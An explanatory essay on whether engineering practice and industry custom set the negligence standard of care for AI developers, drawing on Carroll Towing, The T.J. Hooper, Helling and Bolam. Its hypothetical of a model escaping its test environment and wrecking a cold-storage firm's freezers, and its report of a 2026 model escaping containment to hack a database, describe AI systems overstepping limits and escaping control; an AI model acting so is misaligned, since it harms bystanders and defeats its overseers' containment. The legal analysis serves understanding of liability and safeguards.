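# Whether engineering practice for unforeseen hazards sets the legal standard of care for AI developers

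## Negligence, reasonable care and engineering for unforeseen hazards

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that requires people who injure others through carelessness to compensate them. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with the standard of care, the level of caution the law requires of a person or firm in that position. Negligence covers new technologies without any new statute, so it already applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence. These companies cannot fully predict how their systems will behave, and some of the harm will come from hazards that nobody had specifically identified. Engineers in older safety-critical industries have methods for preparing for such hazards, but whether courts should hold AI developers to those methods is an open question.

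In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new general-purpose AI model against a list of known dangers and finds nothing alarming. The list omits escape from the test environment through an undiscovered flaw in the isolation software, and the model escapes this way while working on an unrelated task. Code it wrote reaches a cold-storage firm with no connection to the developer, shuts down the freezers and ruins the stock. The firm sues, and the developer responds that no AI company had prepared for anything like this.

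The case is a variation on an illustration in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), where researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes through a gap in the company's containment. A real escape followed in July 2026, when an OpenAI model got out of a contained testing environment and hacked into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ramakrishnan recounts the incident in a 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. No developer could now call an escape of that sort unheard of, but developers will be able to say the same of the next kind of accident that surprises them.

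### What a plaintiff has to prove

Lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into four elements, and the plaintiff, the party who sues, must show that each is more likely true than not. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, goes through them with AI in mind. For the cold-storage firm they come to this:

- Duty: the developer owed the firm a duty of care. Everyone owes a general duty not to injure other people or their property carelessly, with or without a contract, so defendants seldom contest this element.
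- Breach: the developer fell below the standard of care, by doing something that a reasonable developer would not have done or by leaving out something that a reasonable developer would have done.
- Causation: the stock would have survived but for the developer's failure, and the link between failure and loss is not too remote for a court to recognise.
- Damage: the firm suffered an actual injury of a kind that negligence law covers. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue him for negligence.

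Everything that follows concerns breach, but a claim can fail on the other elements regardless of the developer's engineering. If the model had tricked the firm out of money instead of ruining its goods, the firm might have had no claim in negligence. As Ramakrishnan points out, courts recognise a duty to guard against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

Breach is usually judged by an objective standard of reasonable care. Choi explains that an unpaid hobbyist and a salaried expert would both have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeller knows, and ignorance of a common technique would excuse neither, but they would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. Engineering for unforeseen hazards fits neither category neatly, because its techniques are old and common in some industries but much less settled in AI development.

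In an American court, a jury ordinarily decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, but the judge decides whether a duty exists and whether the plaintiff has enough evidence of breach for the jury to consider. Expert witnesses explain what other developers test for, what a better test would have cost, and whether it would have caught the flaw. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) raises the concern that judges without deep technical expertise will steer AI development in unintended ways while social norms around the technology are still forming. Ramakrishnan is more concerned about the plaintiff, who must spend money to find out what happened inside the company. He proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, the jury should be free to infer breach from the malfunction alone. If courts adopted this reform, developers would have good reason to present their own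 engineering practice as evidence.

Strict liability and product liability are two alternatives to negligence. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the injuries an activity causes even after taking reasonable precautions. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which courts class as abnormally dangerous. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for defective products. It began as a strict rule, but Choi observes that reasonableness now governs most of it, so it often resembles negligence. Either kind might come to cover AI, but courts hesitate to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing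 law.

How negligence law applies to general-purpose AI models is much less clear, because few disputes about them have got far in court. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. By January 2026 the companies had agreed to settle it along with four related cases, so it will produce no verdict on breach. The American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarise the common law, took up the subject in 2024. Mark Geistfeld, the scholar in charge, said there was not yet enough case law to restate, so the institute is instead drafting principles for courts to use, in a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

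### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care precisely comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Its attendant, the bargee, had been ashore for twenty-one hours when, at about two in the afternoon, two men working from a tug readjusted its mooring lines badly. The barge broke loose with five others and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed it. Tugs close by had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

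The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had itself been careless in leaving her unattended. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables:

- P, the probability that the barge will break away
- L, the gravity of the resulting injury if she does
- B, the burden of adequate precautions

An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the gravity of that harm. Hand put no figures into the formula, and he took burden to include more than money. He wrote that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes, because the barge should not be his prison. Probability and gravity vary with place and time, and both rise in a storm or a crowded harbour. Because crews were constantly moving barges in and out of the crowded wartime harbour, the court held that the owner should have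 had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. It left open whether the bargee had to be there at night.

The comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the risk it removes, which is usually less than the whole risk. In *Carroll Towing*, for example, the court thought the men from the tug would have ignored any protest from a bargee, so having one on board would not have kept the barge at her pier. The owner therefore recovered in full for the collision damage. But a bargee could have called for the pumps, so the owner had to bear one third of the loss from the sinking.

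In symbols, if a precaution lowers the probability of the harm from P₀ to P₁, a reasonable person takes it when B < (P₀ − P₁) × L. Suppose that stronger isolation of a test environment costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a damaging escape from 1% to 0.4%, and that an escape would do $500 million of damage. The risk removed is 0.006 × $500 million, or $3 million, and a developer that saves the $2 million is in breach. If the same work lowered the chance only to 0.8%, it would remove $1 million of risk and the developer could reasonably do without it. (These figures are invented, and in a real case the parties' experts would fight over every one of them.)

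Modern American law still weighs the three variables but does not put them into a formula. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces, lists the primary factors as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. Courts have a body of doctrine on what counts as foreseeable. Developers also face a separate, practical difficulty because they cannot estimate the probability of an event they have never thought of.

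### Three engineering practices

Engineers have the same difficulty. They lengthen the list of hazards, but they also add protections that work without anyone knowing what will go wrong.

A safety margin is capacity, or distance from a limit, that a designer keeps in reserve for errors and for hazards left out of the analysis. For example, a driver who leaves a longer gap than a dry road requires has room for ice, a worn tyre or a child on a bicycle, without having to predict which.

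A precursor is an event that did little or no harm but showed part of how a serious accident could happen. For example, if a kitchen socket sparks once without burning anything and then works normally, the householder now knows that something is wrong behind the wall.

Stop-work authority is the power and duty of workers or managers to halt an operation when they see something unsafe or unexplained. A swimming teacher uses it when she orders everyone out of a pool that has suddenly turned cloudy, even if she does not yet know the cause.

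These practices suit hazards that nobody can list because they do not depend on the cause. The gap between the cars allows for a delay in braking, whatever causes it. The spark reveals a fault that the householder had no reason to look for, and the teacher acts because she has no explanation. In the cold-storage case, a margin might have been a second, independent barrier around the test environment, stronger than the model's measured abilities seemed to require. An earlier run in which the model probed the network and failed would have been a precursor. A technician who noticed unexplained traffic leaving the test machines could have stopped the run.

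Protections against unforeseen hazards are hard to assess with the Hand formula. Their burden is fairly easy to estimate, and the developer bears it even in the many cases where no harm would have occurred. The risk they remove is spread across many hazards, some of which nobody can identify. A court will undervalue these protections if it requires a probability for each hazard, but it could demand them without limit if it accepts any appeal to the unknown.

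### Why AI models surprise their developers

Engineers train large AI models rather than writing them the way programmers write conventional software. As Ramakrishnan describes the process, training begins with a vast array of numbers, the model's weights, set to more or less random values. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text better, and later rounds of training reward it for solving problems. Engineers choose the data, the overall structure and the training target, and find out afterwards what the model can do. For instance, models that developers rewarded only for correct answers began working through long chains of intermediate reasoning because doing so raised their success rate.

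A model's progress in training gives poor warning of the abilities it will gain. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a 2026 paper, describes experiments on the Pythia models, a family of small language models. The experiments covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size, each starting from different random values. Training error falls smoothly in such models, but particular abilities appeared abruptly and at random, when a model learned which parts of a text to attend to for the task. Commercial models are far larger, so the details may not carry over.

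Developers may get better at forecasting new abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) claims success in its own experiments, which used training runs on artificial languages, including some runs rigged so that the ability could never develop. One simple indicator gave no false alarms in ten rigged runs, but it gave false alarms in all ten runs on a language designed to fool it. A combined indicator gave no false alarms in either setting. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses hope that such work will give developers time to prepare for a new ability before it arrives. If it ever does so for commercial models, developers will be less able than they are now to excuse themselves by saying that an ability surprised them.

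Claude Mythos Preview, which the developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a recent example of a model gaining an ability it was not specifically trained for. Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" over its previous best model on many benchmarks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and at first gave access only to selected organisations. The company therefore caught this ability before general release, and developers were already testing models for hacking ability. Anthropic had also introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but the Institute for Security and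 Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, notes the company's admission that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, when staff were already using the model under monitoring.

AI developers foresee some hazards. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them could. A company with sixteen months' notice cannot claim that the hazard was unforeseen.

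### What developers do, what they ought to do, and what they pay for

Arguments about AI liability tend to confuse three questions: what developers do, what they ought to do, and what a court can hold them liable for not doing. The first is factual, and a researcher could answer much of it from test reports and company policies. The second calls for a judgement about risk, cost and other people's interests, which engineers and regulators can make without a lawsuit. The third depends on negligence law and the evidence in the particular case.

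The developer in the cold-storage case hopes that its answer to the factual question will settle the legal one. But since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugs without radios, American courts have treated an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, not as the definition of it. A plaintiff would also be wrong to assume that a developer is liable whenever it omits a safeguard it should have used. If two companies omit the same safeguard and only one company's model gets out of its test environment, the other company owes nothing. Where there is a loss, the plaintiff must still show that the missing safeguard would have prevented it. And a defendant cannot pay more in damages than it has, so, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, liability gives a company no financial reason to guard against the part of a catastrophe that it could never pay for.

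Liability can discourage good engineering practice. Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of being sued to deter developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. A company that carefully studies its own near misses, as an engineer would advise, also creates documents that a plaintiff's lawyer can request in a later lawsuit.

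## Industry custom as evidence of reasonable care

The developer in the cold-storage case relies on industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade usually do, whether or not it is written down. Lawyers usually cite *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that custom is not a complete answer. In that case, two federal judges, one at trial and one on appeal, held a tug owner liable but disagreed about what the custom was.

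### The loss of two coal barges

On 7 March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. About midnight on the 8th they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only harbour of refuge on the way to New York. By noon the next day both tows were in a gale near Atlantic City, too far along to turn back safely. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and its pumps failed. The tugs rescued the crews, and both barges sank on the 10th.

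In *The T.J. Hooper*, the owners of the coal and of the barges argued that the tugs should have sheltered at the Breakwater. The trial judge, Coxe (1931), found no fault with how the tugs' masters had read the weather. The barometer had shown only normal movements, no station on the coast had posted a storm warning, and the only worrying sign that evening was a ring around the moon. But four other tugs, each with three loaded barges, had left the same waters that afternoon, and all four had sheltered at the Breakwater. The three of their masters who testified had all received weather reports by radio, and Coxe was satisfied that none of the tugs would have stopped there without those reports.

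The government broadcast forecasts twice a day from Arlington, Virginia. The morning forecast on the 8th predicted moderate winds, shifting to the east and southeast and increasing on Friday. The evening forecast predicted winds "becoming fresh to strong", still well short of a gale warning. Two of the masters who took shelter said that seeing other tugs head in had helped them decide.

The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received none of these reports. Each carried a radio that belonged to its master, but neither radio worked properly, and the one on the *Montrose* was home-made. The master of the *Montrose* told the court that he would certainly have gone in if he had heard the reports. The master of the *Hooper* said that he "quite likely" would have, though he later qualified his answer. The claim against the tug owner therefore depended on whether the owner had a duty to supply working radios.

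One barge carried too much coal, and the other had been leaking a foot or more a day before it left port, so the barge owner had to share the losses with the tug owner. On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) accepted that sound barges would probably have ridden out the gale, but he did not think this excused the tugs, because a master should not put his tow "to every test which she will survive".

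### Two findings about the custom

Coxe found the use of radios so extensive "as to amount almost to a universal practice", though he acknowledged that many of the sets belonged to the masters. A tug captain named Powell, the tug owner's own witness, testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried an efficient set and that he regarded one as necessary. On Coxe's finding, the tug owner had failed to follow the usual practice of its own trade.

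Hand read the same evidence differently and thought it unfair to say that carriers had a general custom of equipping their tugs with radios. Only one line did so, and the others relied on their crews, "so far as they can be said to have relied at all".

Coxe counted tugs that carried a radio, while Hand counted owners who supplied one. A tug whose master had brought his own set therefore counted toward the custom for Coxe and against it for Hand. The testimony was also muddled. Powell said that his company equipped all its seagoing tugs, yet Coxe listed Powell's own tug among those with a privately owned set. A court could face the same difficulty if engineers at most AI companies ran a certain containment test on their own initiative but only one company required it.

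Although Hand found no general custom, he held the tug owner liable. An adequate radio set cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave great protection to a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges with little power to manoeuvre. Fifteen years later, he turned these considerations into the formula of *Carroll Towing*. The radio statute did not help the owner either. Congress had required radios only on steamers with fifty or more people aboard, and Hand noted that Congress had in mind transmitters for calling for help, which are no use for getting news.

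He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available ...". In that case the courts decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that a defendant cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everybody omits them.

The case is weak evidence that courts will condemn an entire industry, though lawyers quote this passage as its rule. Neither judge was dealing with an industry that lagged as a whole. In Coxe's view, the defendant had failed to adopt radios that the industry already used. Hand wrote immediately after the passage that there was "no custom at all as to receiving sets", and that where some owners had thought the device necessary, the court could say that they were right and the others too slack. To decide the appeal, he needed to hold only that a court may side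 with the careful part of a divided trade. His remarks about a whole calling were therefore dictum, meaning comment that the result did not depend on.

Later accounts often lose this distinction. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes a custom of not having radios, but neither judge found one. In *La Russa v. Four Points at Sheraton* (2003), a New Jersey appeals court said Hand ruled against the tugs despite a custom of leaving crews to supply their own radios. This is closer to his opinion, but he doubted that most owners had relied on their crews at all.

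The cold-storage firm could rely on Hand's holding if at least one AI developer had already built the second barrier around its test environment. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the dictum. Courts do accept the dictum as law. Hand's own court, the Second Circuit, wrote in *Hoemke v. New York Blood Center* (1990) that it was free to hold a defendant to a higher standard than a lagging industry's. But the First Circuit warned in *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996) that a court needs good reason to find that a whole trade has lagged.

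*The T.J. Hooper* offers some support for general precautions against surprises. The owner was liable because it had not given the crews of its two tugs the means to learn of a storm they could not see coming, not because anyone aboard had misjudged a visible one. But a March gale off New Jersey was a familiar hazard, and only its timing was unknown.

### From *Titus* to the Restatement

Some American courts once let custom define reasonable care. Justice Mitchell put this most bluntly in *Titus v. Bradford etc. R*, an 1890 Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision about a railway brakeman's death. A narrow-gauge railway carried the bodies of standard-gauge cars on its own, narrower trucks. Where a body did not fit, workers steadied it with hardwood blocks and telegraph wire. The plaintiff's own witnesses said the company did this regularly, and the defence showed at least two other lines did the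 same.

Mitchell wrote that proof that the practice was dangerous would have made no difference, because "the unbending test of negligence" in methods and equipment was "the ordinary usage of the business". In his view, a jury could judge one person's conduct but could not call the usual way of working negligent, because that would let it dictate the customs of the trade. Mitchell, like Hand, went further than the case required. No witness had called the practice dangerous (the closest was a man who "had his doubts"), and the court held in any case that the brakeman had accepted the risk, having worked on these trains for five or six months and before that on the hoist that moved the car bodies.

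Thirteen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the opposite rule in another brakeman's case, *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* (1903). A man three months into the job had fallen from the roof of a freight car. The roof was slippery and had a nail sticking out of it, and he claimed that the crew had stopped the train suddenly although they knew where he was. The railway objected to the jury instruction about usual practice. Holmes, who wrote the opinion, called the instruction one of the commonplaces of the law. He wrote that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do, but "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence".

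Holmes agreed that anyone riding a freight train must expect some bumping and jerking. But the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a jury to find that this crew, knowing that men were on top of the cars, had a duty to stop gently. Under Mitchell's test, proof that the crew had made an ordinary stop would have defeated the claim.

Hand was therefore restating an established rule in 1932. He cited *Behymer* and several older decisions for it, and admitted that his own court had given some support to the contrary view, most recently that same year.

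The American Law Institute has since written the rule into its Restatements. Under section 295A of the second Restatement, customs are factors to take into account but do not control where a reasonable person would not follow them. Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts divides the rule in two:

- Compliance with custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, but a jury may still find negligence.
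- Departure from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury need not find negligence.

Departing from industry custom counts against a firm only if the departure increases risk. If an AI developer replaced its industry's usual tests with better ones, the change would not count against it.

### What custom can prove

Evidence of custom is useful because it bears on the terms of the Hand formula. If most firms in a trade take a precaution, a competent firm should know about it. The precaution must also work well enough for firms to keep using it, and they must be able to afford it, since they are still in business. A plaintiff who proves the custom therefore has strong evidence that the defendant could have taken the precaution at a bearable cost.

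Knowledge and feasibility need separate proof when practice changes quickly. Hurwitz and Lu discuss two cases about written standards. In *Fillingane v. Siemens Energy & Automation* (2002), the Mississippi court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiff rely on a standard newer than the machine because he was using it to show that a safer design had been feasible. By the same reasoning, if a test became common among AI developers in the autumn, that would be poor evidence of what a developer should have known in the spring, but it might still show that the developer could have run the test then.

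*Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a decision of New York's highest court, is the standard illustration of how each side uses custom. A tenant was severely cut when his bathtub's sliding door, made of ordinary glass, shattered as he opened it. Landlords who installed or replaced bathtub doors had for years been using shatterproof material, and the jury found for the tenant. An intermediate court dismissed the claim because nobody had warned the landlord that the door was dangerous. The highest court held that the evidence of custom was enough to support a finding of negligence, but it ordered a new trial because the trial judge had let the jury hear about safety-glass statutes that did not apply to doors already in place.

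The tenant used custom to show that the landlord had omitted a precaution others took. A landlord who had fitted safety glass and was still sued could have cited the same custom in defense. Section 13 treats the two uses alike, but custom is usually stronger evidence against a defendant who departed from it than for one who followed it. A defendant who omitted a common precaution has to explain why it could not do what its competitors were doing, whereas following the custom shows only that competitors made the same choice, possibly for a bad reason.

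Drawing a conclusion is even harder when nobody takes the precaution. It may cost too much, nobody may have thought of it, or the people it would protect may have no way to make anyone pay for it. All three explanations are consistent with no developer having built a second barrier. To distinguish between them, the cold-storage firm would need evidence such as the price of the barrier or a demonstration that it would have held. An expert's unsupported opinion might not be enough. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels Management Corp.* (2012), a California appeals court upheld judgment for the defendant where the plaintiff's expert had offered only his personal view that the standards should be higher.

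Custom also deserves less weight in a young industry. It merits respect mainly because it reflects what many firms have learned from experience, including from accidents. Hurwitz and Lu observe that customs around a new technology have had little time to incorporate such lessons. They also ask what industry practice means when a small number of firms may set it. In a trade of five companies, one company's change of policy alters what a fifth of the trade does. Such concentration helps plaintiffs who rely on Hand's actual decision, since they need only one careful company to show that practice was divided. It also makes any custom that developers cite in their defence look more like a few management decisions than the settled judgement of a trade.

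### Customers, users and bystanders

The legal scholar Richard Epstein, the best-known defender of custom, argues in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) that courts should let custom set the standard of care where the parties deal with each other by agreement.

The argument for deferring to custom depends on how customs form between people who bargain. A customer pays for the seller's precautions through the price and bears the loss if the seller omits them. When a precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, both sides gain by including it, because the customer will pay more than it costs. Sellers who offer it win business, and others copy them. A custom that has survived many such deals is therefore likely to satisfy the Hand formula. The firms and customers who shaped it also knew the trade better than a judge does, and they were not reacting to a single dramatic accident. Deference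 also lets a firm find out what is required before it acts, instead of having to predict what a jury will decide years later.

*The T.J. Hooper* is an awkward case for anyone who dismisses this argument. The barge owner had hired the tugs under a towing contract and could have insisted on working radios. Towing companies and barge owners were experienced businesses that presumably knew more about gales than the judges in New York did.

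One answer is that owners and customers had not finished bargaining. Radios were still spreading through the trade in 1928, so that year's practice may not be what they would eventually have settled on. This applies with more force to AI developers, whose products and methods change several times a year.

A more general answer is that people outside the bargain have no say in the custom. The earlier example of stronger isolation shows how this works. The isolation cost $2 million and removed $3 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula required it. If the whole $3 million would fall on the developer's customers, they would gladly pay $2 million to avoid it, and the isolation would become customary. Suppose instead that $1 million would fall on customers and $2 million on strangers. The customers would pay at most $1 million, no developer would install the isolation without some outside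 pressure, and the industry's custom would be to leave it out. A court that then deferred to the custom would be excusing developers for the very losses that the custom ignored. (The example leaves aside reputation and regulation, which can push developers to protect strangers without a lawsuit.)

The case for deferring to industry custom in AI is strongest when the harm falls on a large business customer. A bank that licenses a model can employ its own security staff, ask for test results, demand changes and negotiate who will pay if something goes wrong. If banks and developers have settled on how to divide precautions between them, a judge should be slow to change that arrangement.

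Industry custom deserves only modest weight when the injured person is an ordinary user. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clean a drain, mixes the products it suggests and breathes in toxic gas. His only contract with the developer is a set of standard terms he could not change. He cannot inspect the company's tests, and he probably does not know which tests a careful company would run. Competition may protect him against faults that users notice, such as slow or useless answers, but it protects him much less against rare dangers that show up only after an injury.

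The argument gives a court no reason to defer to custom when the injured party is a bystander. The cold-storage firm paid the developer nothing and had no chance to ask for better isolation or to refuse to take part. Evidence of custom would still help a court work out which precautions were known and what they cost, but the developer could not argue that the firm had accepted the industry's level of care.

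Most of the injured parties in the leading cases had some dealings with the defendant. Titus's claim concerned an employee, Behymer was an employee, and Trimarco was a tenant. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the barge owner had a towing contract, and the coal owners had contracts of carriage with the barge owner. In three of these four cases, the courts declined to treat custom as conclusive even though most or all of the parties had some chance to bargain. It would be strange if courts deferred more to custom when the injured person had no such chance.

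### A survey of reported cases

The cases discussed so far are famous and may not be typical of what courts do. Hurwitz and Lu looked for a wider sample. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for decisions that used phrases such as "industry standard" or "technical standard" near words about liability, or that named standards bodies alongside arguments about safer designs. They then read the results and kept the 107 cases that substantively discussed how a standard bore on the decision. The subjects included ladders, forklifts, bicycle helmets and power lines.

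Their main conclusion is that compliance with a standard almost never settles whether a defendant was negligent, and noncompliance is rarely enough by itself to prove negligence. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), for example, a federal court in Michigan treated an industry electrical code and the company's internal standards as nonbinding evidence of negligence. The court gave more weight to the company's failure to comply with a government permit condition, which had legal force of its own. In *Walter Family Grain Growers v. Foremost Pump & Well Services* (2022), a Washington appeals court rejected the idea that regulations set the standard of care, and treated compliance with them as relevant but not conclusive.

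The exceptions mostly come from statutes. Some states presume that a product that met certain government standards was not defective, and Michigan went further and almost completely protected makers of federally approved drugs. Even without such a statute, compliance can help a defendant considerably. Courts in several of the surveyed cases treated it as a reason not to award punitive damages, which are added to punish a defendant for conscious disregard of safety.

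Hurwitz and Lu state that their 107 cases are not a comprehensive dataset and are too few for econometric analysis. They included only reported decisions, so disputes that settled early are missing. They do not report how many cases went each way, so "almost never" is their reading of the sample, not a measured rate. Most of the standards were written documents from standards bodies or government agencies, whereas the custom in *The T.J. Hooper* was an unwritten habit of tug crews, so the survey offers only indirect evidence about unwritten custom.

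Its drafting method is also unusual. The researchers summarised the cases and outlined the survey and AI sections, then gave this material to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and wrote the first draft of both sections. Hurwitz then revised the drafts. The checks included asking the model whether it was making anything up, and telling it that at least one citation was wrong and to find an example.

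Some errors remained in the footnotes. One in the AI section cites a Michigan case called *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which appears to combine two cases that the article cites separately, one from Pennsylvania and one from a federal court in New York. Another, in a part that the model did not draft from the outline, attributes to Hand a phrase about "collective and cumulative learning" that is not in his opinion. A lawyer would have to check any case before relying on the article's account of it. The main conclusion is more reliable, because it agrees with section 13 and with the line of authority from *Behymer* onwards, which the survey did not have to establish.

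## Professional practice as the standard, and whether AI developers are professionals

Following a trade's usual practice is only evidence of reasonable care, but following a profession's accepted practice has traditionally been a full defence. Doctors have benefited most from this rule. If courts extended it to AI developers, the developer in the cold-storage case could win by showing that competent developers did not build a second barrier around their test environments.

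### How the professional standard works

*AI Malpractice* (Choi 2024) explains that the jury has a narrower task in a malpractice case than in an ordinary negligence case. The jury decides whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practice, and it may not consider whether that practice was reasonable.

Where professional practice sets the standard, the plaintiff normally needs an expert witness to prove what that practice is, unless the matter is common knowledge. A practitioner who follows a minority school of thought has the same protection as one who follows the majority. Many states will not hear a claim without a certificate of merit from a member of the profession. In return, professionals cannot disclaim malpractice liability by contract.

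Choi argues that courts adopted the professional standard because some patients die and some clients lose despite competent work, and jurors are too quick to blame the practitioner. The standard lets courts deal with unfit practitioners without letting juries second-guess every judgement in an uncertain field. In his view, it does not simply expect more of professionals, because a profession may demand more than a jury would on some points and less on others. He also denies that courts created it to reward good conduct, since medicine and law had little prestige and plenty of infighting when it began.

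Choi's argument differs from Epstein's defence of custom, which depends on a bargain between seller and customer. The work is equally uncertain whoever gets hurt, so Choi's reasoning could protect a developer even against a claim by a stranger, such as the cold-storage firm.

### The glaucoma test in *Helling v. Carey*

Barbara Helling first saw two ophthalmologists for short-sightedness in 1959, and they fitted her with contact lenses. She returned many times over the next nine years, and they blamed the lenses for her trouble. In October 1968 one of them, Dr Carey, measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma. In this disease, pressure inside the eye damages the optic nerve, usually with few symptoms until much of the damage is irreversible. Helling was 32 and had lost essentially all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten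 years.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. Carey, one of the defendants, testified that about 1 in 25,000 people under 40 or fewer had the disease, compared with two or three per cent of people over 40. The jury found for the doctors. The Supreme Court of Washington reversed, held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, and sent the case back only for a trial on damages. It quoted both *Behymer* and *The T.J. Hooper*, and said that the test was so simple, cheap and harmless that the profession's disregard of it was no excuse.

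*Helling* is a better example than *The T.J. Hooper* of a court finding a whole field's customary practice negligent, because nobody disputed what the profession did and the court had to decide the point that Hand had made only in passing.

The court did no Hand calculation and gave neither a price for the test nor a value for the lost sight. If, for illustration, the test cost $5 and the lost sight were valued at $500,000, the expected loss for each untested patient would be $500,000 ÷ 25,000, or $20. That is more than the test costs, so omitting it would be negligent under the Hand formula.

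But the burden includes following up patients with raised eye pressure as well as the price of the test. Campos-Outcalt and Carmichael (1981), in *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening*, estimated that about one in ten people with raised pressure have glaucoma. They considered pressure screening justified only in combination with a visual field test. Suppose that 1 in 100 younger patients has raised pressure and that each follow-up costs $200. Then 25,000 eye tests lead to 250 follow-ups, which add $50,000 and bring the total to $175,000, and the test still passes. If doctors had to repeat the testing and follow-ups four times between the ages of 20 and 40 to catch that one case in time, the total would be $700,000, and the profession's practice would have been reasonable.

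The result therefore depends on figures the court never asked for. It reasoned that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. The court was considering the case from the position of the person who turned out to be ill, while the doctors had to choose a policy for everyone. However, Helling was already seeing them repeatedly, and one test in nine years would have added little to the cost of those visits.

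Justice Utter, joined by two other members of the nine-judge court, agreed with the result but was uncomfortable calling the doctors careless, because they had taken all the precautions their profession commonly prescribed. He thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, and he was willing to impose it where a simple, harmless test gives a definite answer and early treatment prevents irreversible damage.

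The Washington legislature responded with a statute that measured health professionals by the skill, care and learning that others in the profession possess. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the state's highest court held that the *Helling* rule had survived the statute. The patient was 54, and severe short-sightedness had doubled her risk of glaucoma. Her doctor measured her eye pressure and got a borderline reading, but he did not do the further tests that could have shown whether she had the disease. Her case suggests that the pressure test is less definitive than the court had assumed in *Helling*.

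The cold-storage firm could use *Helling* most easily to argue for a precaution that resembles the eye test, such as a cheap alarm for unexplained traffic leaving the test machines. It would find the case harder to use for an expensive second barrier that slows research. *Helling* also does not show how a court should value a precaution against a hazard that nobody has named, because ophthalmologists knew about glaucoma and could estimate how common it was.

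### *Bolam* and *Bolitho*

English law started from a rule much like the American one. In 1954 John Bolam fractured his hips during a seizure caused by electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital. The doctor had given him no muscle relaxant, and staff had done little to restrain him. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants, which carried risks of their own. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors take a different view. The jury found for the hospital. English courts later applied the same test to other professions.

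*Bolam* left it unclear whether a defendant could win merely by finding respectable experts to support him. The House of Lords answered in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital had trouble breathing, and the doctor did not come when a nurse called her. His heart stopped and he suffered brain damage. Only a tube in his windpipe would have saved him, and the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The court therefore had to decide whether not inserting one would have been negligent, and the experts disagreed.

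The health authority won, but Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that expert support is not conclusive. The court must be satisfied that the experts' opinion has a logical basis, and in particular that they have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected that judges would rarely reject the opinion of competent medical experts.

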